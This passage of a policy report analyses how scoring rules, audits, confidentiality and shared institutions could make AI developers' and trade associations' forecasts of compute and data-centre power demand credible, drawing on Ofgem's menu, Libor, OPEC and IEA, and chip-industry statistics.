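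That changes if the developer gains something elsewhere from a high report, such as a larger share of scarce chips. If each extra thousand chips in the report is worth g, then:

Net gain from inflating by s = g × s − k × s²

The developer keeps inflating until one more unit of inflation costs as much as it brings in, which happens at s = g ÷ 2k. The table uses g = $1 million and k = $20,000.

| Chips added to the report | Gain elsewhere | Payment lost | Net gain |
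|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 25,000 | $25 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 40,000 | $40 million | $32 million | $8 million |
| 50,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |

The developer adds 25,000 chips to its report. If its outside gain doubled, it would add 50,000, so the body has to raise k in step with that gain. A body that knew g could subtract 25,000 from the report. The developer wouldn't respond by exaggerating more, as it could if false reports were free, because each further chip costs more than the last. But g differs between developers and changes with the chip market.

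Raising k tenfold, to $200,000, would cut the exaggeration to 2,500 chips, but it would also make the penalty for honest mistakes ten times as large. If the developer's sincere forecasts typically miss by 30,000 chips, the average penalty for an honest report would rise from $18 million to $180 million. The fixed fee can cover that average, but about one honest forecast in twenty would miss by 60,000 chips or more and incur a penalty of at least $720 million.

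With penalties this large, a developer may change its chip use to match its report. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (Singhal, Mitridati and Romao, 2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier payment scheme for wind farms, which assumed that owners couldn't alter their output, when they can often reduce it. An AI developer that is 60,000 chips short of its forecast would save about $24,000 in penalties for each extra chip it used, while renting an H100-equivalent for a month costs around $3,200 at the $4.50 an hour that Google pays SpaceX. The body would therefore have to measure use over a whole year, which would raise the cost of renting extra chips to match the forecast to about $39,000 each.

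Reducing the outside gain is much cheaper than paying a bigger reward. If chip makers and utilities never see individual reports, a developer can't use its report to get a larger share. Suppose this lowers g from $1 million to $10,000 per thousand chips. The weaker rule then leaves an exaggeration of only 250 chips. Confidentiality can therefore improve honesty more than a bigger reward can, provided the developer doesn't also care about the published total.

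### Under-reporting in European power markets

Companies can also gain by reporting too little. Koumpis and colleagues compared the electricity that buyers ordered a day ahead in three European countries with what customers used, and found that orders were persistently too low, mostly overnight and in the evening. They blame companies that both buy electricity and own generators. When such a company orders too little, the grid operator has to buy more at the last minute, and the company's generators earn a higher price.

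They rule out forecasting error because the gap stays on one side over long periods. Such a lasting gap is stronger evidence than a few misses in one direction, but it doesn't show who caused the gap or why. If the day-ahead figures leave out electricity that customers buy through longer contracts, honest buyers would also produce a one-sided gap.

The market operator doesn't know how much each participant used, so it can't score individual reports. Koumpis and colleagues propose forecasting total demand with and without each participant's report, and paying the participant according to how much the report improved the forecast. A stronger penalty deters more lying, but costs honest participants more when their demand differs from the average. They prove that in a large market, a well-chosen penalty makes both the remaining incentive to lie and the cost to honest participants small. This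 result is of little use for compute, because five AI developers would supply most of the reports.

### What an audit has to find

A fine deters shading if:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain from shading

Without a scoring rule, the fine alone has to deter the developer that gains $25 million elsewhere by adding 25,000 chips to its report. If auditors examine one report in five and recognize a false one half the time, the chance of detection is 10%, so the fine has to exceed $250 million. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine just over $50 million would be enough.

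The auditor also has to recognize a lie, and a wrong forecast doesn't show that the developer lied. Suppose the body fines every developer whose forecast misses by more than 30,000 chips. If the typical error is 30,000, an honest developer gets fined about 32% of the time, and one that inflates its forecast by 25,000 chips gets fined about 47% of the time. Lying raises the risk by only 15 percentage points, so the fine must be about $167 million to cancel a $25 million gain from lying. Honest developers would then pay an average of $53 million each for honest forecasting errors.

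Rewarding balanced errors has a similar problem. Ofgem once proposed paying National Grid up to £42,000 a month for electricity demand forecasts that were too high exactly as often as they were too low, according to the Smith Institute, which reviewed the plan for National Grid. An unbiased forecaster who makes 30 independent forecasts a month would get an even split in only about one month in seven.

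An auditor should compare the report with the forecast that the company's board saw at the time, and check both against budgets and chip orders. A company could doctor its board papers too, but then its own managers would be working from false figures. Rewards don't remove the need for these checks. The economist Paul Joskow points out in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* that incentive schemes still depend on the auditing and accounting used in traditional regulation.

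### Ofgem's menu

Ofgem sets the income of the companies that own Britain's gas and electricity networks. Each has a local monopoly and tells Ofgem how much it will need to spend over the coming years. If a company persuades Ofgem to allow £100 million and spends £90 million, it keeps part of the £10 million difference, so it has a reason to forecast high.

Ofgem responded with the Information Quality Incentive, a menu of contracts. According to the economics consultancy Oxera, the theory comes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. A company that can cut its costs prefers a contract that lets it keep a large share of any savings, while one that expects high costs prefers a contract that makes customers bear more of any overspending. Each company's choice therefore reveals the costs it expects.

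Under Ofgem's menu, a company made its choice by submitting a forecast. The table shows part of the menu for electricity and gas transmission, from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). The figures are the company's profit or loss when Ofgem's own estimate of the cost is 100.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of savings or overspending | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% |
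| Fixed payment | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Result if it spends 90 | 7.50 | 7.13 | 6.50 | 5.63 |
| Result if it spends 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Result if it spends 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 |

For example, a company that forecasts 120 and spends 110 has spent 10 more than Ofgem's estimate. It bears 45% of that, or 4.50, and receives a fixed payment of 2.00, so it loses 2.50. With an accurate forecast of 110, it would have lost 2.38. Each bold figure is the best result in its row and falls where the forecast equals the spending. In practice, Ofgem also let the forecast count for 25% of the allowance, then adjusted the fixed payments to keep the results the same.

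The menu is in effect a scoring rule. A forecast that differs from spending by s costs the company 0.00125 × s², so k is 0.00125, which is a very weak penalty. A company that inflates a £1 billion forecast by £200 million loses £5 million. Ofgem found that under the gas distribution menu, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million gave up just £0.3 million.

### How it performed

Partway through the price controls that began in 2013, Ofgem compared companies' original spending forecasts with their updated ones. The original forecasts were 1% to 23% too high, depending on the sector and on how Ofgem had assessed the plans. In its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem decided to drop the menu for gas and electricity transmission and for gas distribution, concluding that the incentive had been too weak and that the menu was complex and often misunderstood.

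Its main objection was that the menu works only if the regulator's own estimate is independent of the companies' forecasts. The consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates had warned in its *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018) that such independence was unlikely, particularly in transmission, where Ofgem assessed projects that the companies had proposed.

Even a small influence is enough to upset the menu. Suppose Ofgem's estimate rises by 10p for every extra £1 that a company forecasts. The company keeps about half of what it doesn't spend, so each extra £1 is worth about 5p to it. The earlier formula gives:

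s = 0.05 ÷ (2 × 0.00125) = 20

A company that expected to spend 100 would do best to forecast about 120. That difference is close to the largest gaps Ofgem observed, although the match doesn't prove that this incentive caused them.

Ofgem considered a stronger menu with a k of 0.005, four times as high. The same company would then inflate its forecast by about 5. But a company that honestly forecast 130 and spent 100 would lose 4.5 instead of 1.1, compared with what it would get by forecasting accurately.

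A menu can also fail because of its timing. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting* (2015) argues that companies have a reason to tell the truth only if they forecast once, before the regulator reveals its own figure. Otherwise they can adjust their forecasts to that figure. Ofgem set the terms for most companies using revised plans. The water regulator, Ofwat, also dropped its menu, after the competition authority refused to apply it to Bristol Water. That menu differed in that companies chose their share of savings after Ofwat had set their allowances.

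Some of the underspending had causes other than inflated forecasts. CEPA found that companies had become more efficient, and that labour and materials had cost less than Ofgem assumed. Gas companies also saved money because the safety regulator gave them more freedom over how to replace old iron pipes. When the companies made their forecasts, nobody could have called them dishonest for leaving out these savings.

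The menu may have helped. Frontier Economics reports evidence that companies put more effort into accurate forecasts under it, though a New Zealand network association submitted that report to its own regulator. One British network company told Ofgem that the menu had worked better than having no incentive. Nobody can measure how much it helped, because there was no group of similar companies without a menu to compare against.

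Ofgem replaced it with rules that depend on how well Ofgem can check a cost. Companies keep 50% of savings on costs that Ofgem can estimate independently and 15% on costs that are harder to check. Each company gets a single rate, weighted by its mix of the two, so a company with 60% of its costs in the first group keeps 36% of its savings (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15%). If Ofgem removes a poorly justified cost from the second group, the company also pays a penalty of 10% of that cost.

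The audit condition shows how weak that penalty is. If the company adds £1 that it won't need and Ofgem accepts it, the company keeps 36p. If Ofgem removes it, the company pays 10p. With p as the chance that Ofgem removes it, padding stops paying when:

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 36

p > 78%

Ofgem chose a low rate because losing the money from the allowance already hurts the company. Companies still request considerably more than they get. According to Oxera (2025), Ofgem in December 2025 allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested for the next period, up from 84% in the previous round. Some of the other 15% may have been sincere requests for spending that Ofgem thought inefficient.

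A neutral body that used a menu for compute plans would have the same problem with independence. It could use outside estimates of chip use in place of Ofgem's figure, but Epoch AI's main estimate for OpenAI starts from a capacity figure that OpenAI published. If OpenAI knew that its reward depended on that estimate, it would have a new reason to skew the figure it publishes.

### A test with simulated AI providers

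*Bridging the Information Gap*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Energies*, applies the idea to AI companies. Its scheme pays AI providers to report their coming demand and checks their reports. In a test on synthetic data with 16 providers over 90 days, the squared error of the forecast fell by 65.1%. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, and the typical error fell by about 41% (the square root of the remaining 34.9% is about 59%).

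The result shows that the payments can work if companies respond to them as the model assumes, but it can't show that real companies do. The scheme also uses forecasts made one day ahead, when a provider already knows which chips it has and much of the work they will do. A forecast for 2029 depends on products and customers that don't exist yet.

Daily forecasts also produce results quickly. Sixteen providers forecasting daily for 90 days would produce 1,440 outcomes. If five AI developers each made one long-range forecast a year, collecting as many would take 288 years. A developer would also wait years for its reward, and the managers who wrote the forecast might have left by then.

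### If companies coordinate or refuse

Most proofs that companies will report honestly consider one company at a time. In the scheme by Singhal and colleagues, for instance, no electricity producer can gain by misreporting if the others report truthfully. Several companies may still gain by misreporting together.

Suppose five AI developers would all benefit from a higher published total, because chip makers would build more factories and prices would fall. Each extra thousand chips in the total is worth $200,000 to every developer. With a k of $20,000, each developer acting alone adds 5,000 chips to its report ($200,000 ÷ $40,000), so the total is 25,000 too high. If all five coordinate, they count the benefit to the whole group, $1 million per thousand chips. Each then adds 25,000, and the total is 125,000 too high.

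When developers compete for a fixed supply, an agreement among them can instead make their reports more honest. Exaggerated orders mostly cancel out in that case, so the group would save money if everyone reported honestly. A neutral body should therefore worry most about collusion over figures that influence total supply, grid investment or regulation.

Comparing companies with one another makes collusion easier, because five developers that all add 20% to their forecasts will look consistent. Ofgem acknowledged that its cost benchmarks might come from models that include companies' forecasts, which would give them the same weakness. Scoring each developer's forecast against its actual use avoids this problem, but the body has to wait until that use is known.

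Making companies compete for a single reward would discourage them from helping one another. Ofgem proposed such a reward in 2018 and abandoned it, partly because of this risk.

A company can also refuse to report. The network companies Ofgem regulates have to submit a plan because they need a licence to operate, but AI developers don't need anything from a neutral body. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes that grid and data-center operators are generally unwilling to share proprietary data, though it states this as background and doesn't test it.

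Economists call a scheme "individually rational" if every participant expects to be at least as well off inside it as outside. A single fee can't achieve this for developers whose demand is more or less predictable. Take the original k of $20,000 and a fee of $18 million:

| Typical honest error | Average penalty | Average result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | $2 million | $16 million gain |
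| 30,000 chips | $18 million | No gain or loss |
| 50,000 chips | $50 million | $32 million loss |

The developer with the least predictable demand refuses to take part, although the body would probably learn the most from its report. A higher fee for uncertain developers would persuade it to join, but then every developer would claim to be uncertain. The body could limit the largest penalty, but this would weaken the incentive for accuracy when a forecast is already far off.

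A law could require developers to take part, or utilities could make participation a condition of service, alongside the deposits and minimum payments they already demand. Either would solve the problem of refusal. But if a utility could see the answers, developers would regain the outside gain from misreporting that confidentiality had removed.

### A trial for compute plans

Before a trial began, each AI developer would give an independent auditor access to the forecasts it prepares for its own board. Every quarter, the developer would report its expected compute use 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The auditor could measure shading as soon as a report arrived by comparing it with the internal forecasts.

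The body would decide at random which reports earn a reward for accuracy and tell the developer before it reports. It would also vary k. If the formula is right, doubling k should halve the shading. The body would also let chip makers see the individual figures from some reports, again chosen at random, while the rest would only be added to a total. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the shading occurs because chip makers can see the figures.

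A trial with five developers would produce 60 reports a year. Suppose unrewarded reports are 20% too high on average, with a typical spread of 20 percentage points, and rewards halve the exaggeration. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 63 reports with a reward and 63 without, or roughly two years. Three or four years is more realistic because reports from the same company resemble one another. Testing several values of k would take longer.

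The rewards would have to be real, and the body would pay them only after measuring each developer's compute use from cloud billing records and chip inventories. It would also need to publish how many companies it invited and how many refused or left, because a trial that kept only the two most predictable developers would reveal little about the industry.

The scheme works if rewarded reports are closer than unrewarded ones to the internal forecasts, and those forecasts still match the company's budgets and chip orders. If the reports and internal forecasts change together but the orders don't, developers have learned to distort both. If unrewarded reports that only the neutral body sees are already honest, the body can keep reports confidential without paying for rewards.

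## What would make one figure credible when trade associations disagree?

A trial like this would take years to produce results. Until then, lawmakers and grid planners have to choose among figures quoted by trade associations, whose members gain from different answers.

### What three associations want

The Electric Power Supply Association (EPSA) represents companies that own power plants and sell electricity in competitive markets. In September 2026, EPSA cited a Goldman Sachs projection that US data-center power demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, and called for forecasts that separate real demand from speculative requests. Turcotte writes for EPSA that its members, unlike regulated utilities, have no captive customers to pay for a plant nobody needs (*Forecasting Future Electricity Demand Is Like Trying to Hit a Moving Target*, 2026).

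EPSA's members also profit from high forecasts, at least in the short term. PJM's independent market monitor found that forecasts of unbuilt data centers raised prices in a recent capacity auction by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Owners of existing plants received the higher price. EPSA's call for stricter forecasts is more believable because it goes against this short-term interest, but it also fits its members' longer-term interest in keeping utilities from building competing plants.

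The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) represents the country's investor-owned utilities, which earn a regulated return on what they invest. If shareholders fund half of a $1 billion plant and regulators allow a 10% return on that half, the shareholders earn $50 million in the first year. Morningstar's *2026 Utilities Sector Overview Insights* (2026) points out that regulation determines whether shareholders profit from such spending or can't recover the cost of the plants. Utilities as a group expect to invest $1.4 trillion through 2030, so they have a strong reason to welcome a high forecast.

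The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) also publishes a weekly count of electricity output. *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026) reports that output in the week ending July 4 was 7.7% higher than a year earlier. Over the previous 12 months, the increase was 2.3%. Both figures can be accurate, but the weekly one mostly reflects a heat wave. EEI's chief executive, Drew Maloney, called the record week a preview of what the future grid must handle. A reader who took the weekly figure for the trend would overestimate growth more than threefold.

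The Data Center Coalition represents companies that own, operate or lease data centers. Its members want utilities to build enough power capacity in time, which gives them a reason to favor high forecasts. But high forecasts also raise the prices members pay and strengthen the case for charging them separately. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, says members already pay the full cost of their power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026).

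The Data Center Coalition's *Data Centers as Large Loads Educational Overview* (2025), a presentation to PJM, contains no demand forecast. It recommends ways to improve other people's forecasts, including standard reporting, independent data and checks of past forecasts against outcomes. It also suggests that planners consider whether a developer has a "proven track record". Lucas Fykes of the coalition made the same suggestion in North Carolina, according to WFDD (2025). A developer's past completions probably help predict future ones, but the test would also favor the coalition's established members over new companies.

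AI companies may soon have a second association representing them. Tyler Norris, an executive at Google, announced the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026. He said it would file comments in regulatory proceedings, and that the existing group, the Data Center Coalition, doesn't, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). However, the coalition had filed comments with FERC in at least one earlier proceeding.

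The three older associations agree on more than their press releases suggest. EEI welcomed efforts to improve demand forecasts, and the coalition urged regulators to ask utilities for more information, according to Fortune (2025). There is also some agreement about the past. A review that the coalition released attributes roughly half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data-center load, and PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion in capacity charges, or 46%, to data centers. The two shares are similar, though they measure slightly different things. The associations mainly disagree about who should build the power plants and who should pay.

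### How far apart the figures are

Politicians quote a much wider range than the associations do. At one House hearing, they cited figures for US load growth ranging from 5% to 20% a year, according to Latitude Media. At another, in April 2026, a lawmaker added 224 GW of expected demand growth to 105 GW of plants due to retire and concluded that the country would be 329 GW short, according to a transcript from the Carbon Capture Coalition (2026). That total ignores the power plants that companies will build in the meantime.

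Some widely quoted forecasts measure different quantities. BloombergNEF expects about 118 GW of US data-center demand by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts 426 TWh of consumption that year (The Straits Times, *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*). *OPC asks PJM Board to intervene to protect customers*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, gives a figure for growth in PJM's region alone. The table converts these figures to US data-center capacity in 2030 where possible.

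| Published figure | What it counts | Where and when | US capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 GW, cited by EPSA | Data-center power demand | US, 2027 | About 118 GW if the yearly increase continues |
| 118 GW, from Walton | Data-center demand, estimated from chips | US, 2030 | 118 GW |
| 426 TWh, from The Straits Times | Electricity used in a year | US, 2030 | About 84 GW if sites average 58% of capacity |
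| 60 GW, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel | Data-center growth submitted by utilities | PJM, by 2030 | Covers only part of the country |
| 84 GW, from Howland | Contracts with large customers | American Electric Power (AEP), various years | Covers one utility group |
| 224 GW, from the Carbon Capture Coalition | Growth in demand from all customers | US, over ten years | Includes homes and factories |

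EPSA's and BloombergNEF's figures differ because they are for different dates. Goldman Sachs expects an increase of 35 GW in two years, or 17.5 GW a year. Three more years at that pace would bring the total from 66 GW to about 118 GW. The close match is partly luck, because Goldman Sachs may not expect growth to continue at that rate.

Different definitions explain about half of the gap between BloombergNEF and the IEA, if BloombergNEF's 118 GW measures capacity. The IEA's 426 TWh of annual consumption is an average load of 49 GW, which is 69 GW below BloombergNEF's figure. But the Harvard-led study of large US data centers estimated that they drew 58% of their capacity on average. At that rate, the IEA's figure implies 84 GW of capacity, which leaves a gap of 34 GW. If sites averaged 70% of capacity, the remaining gap would be 49 GW.

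The PJM and AEP figures overlap in coverage because several of AEP's utilities are in PJM's region. Adding the figures, which gives 144 GW, would count some customers twice.

A missing definition can also hide a contradiction. EPSA's statement describes Goldman Sachs's figure of 17.5 GW a year only as "power demand", which could mean capacity or average load. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that EIA expected total US electricity use to rise 2% in both 2026 and 2027. Measured against EEI's output figure, that is about 87 TWh a year. If the 17.5 GW is capacity, and sites average 58% of it, the new data centers would use 89 TWh, which would take up all the growth EIA expected and leave nothing for new factories. If it is average load, they would use 153 TWh, and the two forecasts can't both be right.

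### Oil stocks, counted twice

The US oil industry has long had two sets of weekly figures. The American Petroleum Institute (API), its trade association, runs a voluntary survey of how much oil companies have in storage and releases the totals on Tuesday afternoons. EIA usually publishes its own count the next morning, based on a survey that companies must answer by law.

The two counts sometimes move in opposite directions. For the week ending September 6, 2024, API reported that commercial crude stocks had fallen by about 2.8 million barrels, while EIA reported that they had risen by about 0.8 million. The difference of 3.6 million barrels was less than 1% of the roughly 419 million in storage, and an error that small in the total can reverse the sign of a weekly change.

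API can't easily bias its figures for long, because the bias would show up against EIA's count. But many of the same companies report to both, so a company that gave both the same false figure would distort both totals. The Data Center Coalition could publish a similar count of operating capacity, which people could compare with the results of Form EIA-872. The oil comparison also works because oil in a tank already exists and can be measured, whereas two surveys of plans for 2030 could agree and both be wrong.

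### OPEC and the International Energy Agency

OPEC and the IEA make longer-term oil forecasts and have opposing interests. OPEC represents oil-exporting countries, which want investors to keep funding new production. Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo.

In July 2023, OPEC forecast that world oil demand would grow by 2.25 million barrels a day in 2024, while the IEA forecast 1.1 million. OPEC kept its forecast for more than a year before starting to lower it. By early 2025, OPEC put the actual growth at about 1.5 million and the IEA at about 0.9 million. Measured against each organization's own estimate of actual growth, OPEC's forecast was too high by 0.75 million and the IEA's by 0.2 million.

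More surprisingly, they still disagreed about the year after it was over, though the gap had narrowed from 1.15 million barrels a day to 0.6 million. World demand is above 100 million barrels a day, so an error of 0.6% in measuring the total is enough to cause a gap of that size. Many countries publish consumption data late or incompletely, and each organization fills in the missing figures in its own way.

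Both organizations support the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), a shared database that six international bodies began in 2001. More than 90 countries submit monthly figures for production, consumption, trade and stocks on a standard form. The International Energy Forum, whose members include exporters and importers, coordinates JODI. The database lets forecasters on either side see which figures the other side started from. It doesn't produce a forecast, and its data still have gaps.

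OPEC also has experience with members that misreport. A country that exceeds its OPEC production limit has a reason to report less than it pumps. OPEC therefore publishes two sets of production figures, one from the countries and another from outside sources such as consultancies and trade publications, and uses the outside figures to judge whether members comply. Even so, the group being checked can stop accepting an outside source, as OPEC and its allies did in 2022 when they dropped the IEA and added two consultancies.

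A neutral body could publish AI developers' own totals beside an estimate from chip sales. Readers could then see when the gap between the two changed, which a single blended figure would hide.

### Pooled sales figures from chip makers

Competing chip makers have shared sales data since 1986 through World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a nonprofit they run. Members submit monthly sales by product and region, and WSTS publishes totals. Suppliers, customers and investors use these figures widely, partly because the largest members are listed companies whose revenue is also audited.

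Members also agree on a forecast twice a year, but these forecasts have been much less reliable. The table compares each autumn's forecast for the following year with the sales that WSTS later recorded.

| Year | Forecast the autumn before | Actual sales | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $557 billion | $527 billion | 6% too high |
| 2024 | $588 billion | $631 billion | 7% too low |
| 2025 | $697 billion | About $792 billion | 12% too low |

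These errors don't look like deliberate slanting, since they go in both directions. The members knew their own order books and still underestimated the AI boom. If chip makers can miss by 12% a few weeks before the year begins, a neutral body that pools AI developers' plans will probably miss by more than that three years ahead. A consensus forecast also hides how much the members disagreed.

Companies are less willing to share orders than sales. SEMI, the association of chip-equipment makers, published both for North American companies until January 2017. It then stopped publishing orders, which had indicated future sales, because some participants no longer considered it necessary to report them. The public WSTS categories, such as memory and logic, don't separate out AI chips. Nvidia has such a large share of AI chip sales that a separate total would nearly reveal its own sales.

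### Libor

Libor shows how badly a respected figure can fail when it depends on estimates from companies with money at stake. It was meant to measure the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another, and it set payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. A trade association, the British Bankers' Association, ran it.

Every morning, each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate it would have to pay to borrow. For a panel of 16, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. This limited how far one bank could move the average. If the estimates ran from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01, the middle eight averaged 3.085%. If the bank that estimated 3.12% had said 2.90% instead, its estimate would have been among the four lowest, and the average would have fallen only to 3.075%.

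A change of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 on a $10 billion position over three months, and some traders asked colleagues to adjust their estimates for that reason. During the financial crisis, banks also had a motive to report low estimates, because each estimate was published with the bank's name and a high one suggested that other lenders thought the bank might fail. When many banks reported low estimates, dropping the highest and lowest didn't help.

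Regulators fined Barclays about $450 million in 2012, and banks eventually paid some $9 billion in total. But individual cases were harder to prove. In 2022, a US appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't shown that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. An estimate of the interest rate on a hypothetical loan is hard to prove false, and so is an AI developer's estimate of its chip use in 2030.

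After the scandal, the banks' individual estimates stayed secret for three months, which gave banks less reason to use them to look healthy. Regulators later replaced Libor. The main dollar rates ended in June 2023, and most new contracts now use SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans backed by US government debt. Lenders make more than $1 trillion of these loans a day, so a bank would have to trade a very large amount at a loss to move the rate.

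SOFR is harder to manipulate than Libor, but it leaves out the risk that a bank might fail, which Libor was partly meant to capture. Counting only signed compute contracts would also make a figure harder to manipulate but change what it measures. A neutral body should therefore publish the contracted total separately and build its forecast on top of it.

### The regulator's questions and the House bill

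In 2025, David Rosner, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, wrote to six regional grid operators to ask how they work with utilities across regions to avoid counting the same request twice. He also asked how they verify when a large customer will open, whether they apply consistent criteria before adding it to a forecast, and how they estimate how much electricity it will actually use. Rosner wrote that improving forecasts by even a few percentage points could affect billions of dollars in investment and customer bills.

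The letter was a request for information, so it didn't require anyone to match applications. State regulators described the same problem at a roundtable held by NARUC, their national association. They said one proposal often appears in several states' queues and that developers were playing states off against each other. PJM has tightened its own rules and let only requests with firm commitments affect its capacity auctions. The Washington Examiner's *‘Ghost projects’ haunt power grid planners and taxpayers* quotes a PJM spokesperson describing the reforms as everything "within our authority", but that authority covers only PJM's own region.

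The U.S. House of Representatives' *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act* (2026) would make regulators compare methods. Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in June with Representative Menendez. It passed in committee by 47 votes to 0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026), and the full House passed it on September 15. As introduced, it would work like this:

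1. Within 90 days, FERC divides the country into regions and sets up a joint board for each. A board has one member from each state's utility commission and a FERC commissioner as chair.
2. The boards study how utilities collect data, how accurate and open their forecasts are, and whether large customers have made financial commitments. They then report the best practices to FERC.
3. Within a year, FERC sends Congress a report with recommendations for using those practices consistently across states. The boards dissolve the next day.
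4. State regulators have up to two years to consider the recommendations and decide whether to adopt them.

If FERC took the full 90 days to set up the boards, the boards would have about nine months for the whole job. States could also reject the advice, and utilities that state regulators don't supervise wouldn't have to consider it.

The boards would not publish a demand forecast or collect data from companies, and no one would be left to check later whether the new methods worked. The boards' main benefit would be agreement on definitions, and state commissioners who helped write the recommendations might be more willing to adopt them. The permitting act that became law in December doesn't obviously fill the gap. The contents list in a U.S. Senate draft, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on collecting data about computing loads but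 none on load forecasting.

### One definition for everyone

A credible body would first have to define what it counts, and US law shows how hard this is. Legal 500 found several definitions of a data center in the September version of the permitting bill. One covered a single location of any size. Another covered loads of 20 MW or more, including the combined load of several sites with the same owner. A company with three 8 MW sites would have had three data centers under the first definition and one 24 MW data center under the second.

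Utility forecasts have the same problem. E3 (2025) found that each utility uses its own approach, so outsiders struggle to compare or add up the results. In a letter about PJM's 2026 forecast, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel complained of "widely varying standards" for including data centers. PJM (2025) replied that it had published a document explaining how it evaluates requests, so a regional forecaster can at least set common rules for its members.

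The Data Center Coalition objects that data centers differ too much for a single approach. One building may have many tenants behind a single meter, and the coalition argues that a meter can't distinguish one kind of computing from another. That is true, but it is a reason to collect data from both the building's owner and its tenants. The owner can report the building's capacity, peak load and yearly consumption, and the tenants can report their chips and what they use them for. The body would publish separate forecasts for power and compute.

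### Access to each company's figures

To remove duplicates, the body needs to know which customer is behind each request, which totals don't show. Proposals presented to NASEO, the association of state energy officials, include a shared database of large-load forecasts and consistent weighting of projects. The database would be much more useful if it recorded requests individually.

Companies can reasonably fear leaks, and Libor suggests that publishing individual reports can make the reports less honest. The body should therefore publish only totals, preferably with CIPSEA's legal protection. Some risk would remain, because a single database of every company's plans would attract hackers more than many separate ones. The body could reduce that risk by storing company names apart from the figures and deleting plans after comparing them with outcomes.

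EEI might support such access. Maloney has said that greater transparency from AI and data-center developers will be important as communities judge new projects, according to T&D World's *EEI, Entergy Leaders Highlight Affordability, Grid Investment and Data Center Growth*. But that would be other companies' data, and the body would also need utilities' records.

### Money from more than one side

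Oil companies fund API and oil exporters fund OPEC, so people who dislike their figures can always point to who pays. A body funded equally by AI developers, utilities, independent generators and the government would be harder to dismiss, because no group would control more than a quarter of its budget.

Shared funding may lead staff to avoid any figure that would offend a funder and choose one in the middle, whatever the evidence shows. If data-center developers wanted a forecast of 120 GW and generators wanted 80 GW, 100 GW would be a comfortable choice even if the data supported 75 GW. The funders should therefore commit money for several years at a time and have no vote on the forecast. A reserve worth one year's budget would cover the loss of one group's share for four years.

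Associations that disagree could publish their own forecasts from the same data, as OPEC and the IEA can do with JODI. If the Data Center Coalition still expected 120 GW, it would have to identify the assumption that made its forecast different.

### Revisions with reasons

Large changes are common in this field. E3 reports that Georgia Power's expected large-load additions fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 because projects left its pipeline. An outsider who saw only the new total couldn't tell whether customers had canceled or the utility had changed its method.

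A body that often changes its forecast may look unreliable, and this could tempt it to leave a figure alone for too long. OPEC's 2024 forecast shows the cost of waiting. It is better to revise on fixed dates and split each change into its causes. For example, a 2030 forecast might rise from 100 GW to 110 GW:

- New projects: +15 GW
- Projects delayed past 2030: −8 GW
- A broader definition of a data center: +3 GW

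Readers would see that demand explains only part of the increase. The body should also recalculate its old forecasts under the new definition. Otherwise, anyone who later compared the forecasts would mistake the extra 3 GW for growth.

### A public record of who was right

The Data Center Coalition and state energy officials both want forecasters to check past forecasts against outcomes, but there is little to check yet. In its comments on PJM's accuracy report, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) noted that little historical data existed from before 2024 on data-center loads of this size.

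The body could start by testing its one- and two-year forecasts against a simple trend. If its one-year forecasts were repeatedly less accurate than the trend, there would be little reason to expect its five-year forecasts to do better. The body could also use scoring rules to check its published ranges. If outcomes fell outside its 90% ranges half the time, the ranges would be too narrow.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If the body predicted a power shortage and data-center developers moved their projects abroad, demand would fall below the forecast even though the forecast had been reasonable. The body should therefore state the power supply, chip supply and prices it assumed, and later recalculate the forecast with the actual values. Any remaining error would be its own mistake about demand.

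The same record should include the figures that associations use in public. Each association would give one number for the same quantity, area and date, or confirm that it stands by a figure it has quoted. The 66 GW that EPSA has cited for 2027 would be a good first entry once Goldman Sachs specified whether the figure is capacity or average load. The outcome would be known in early 2028.
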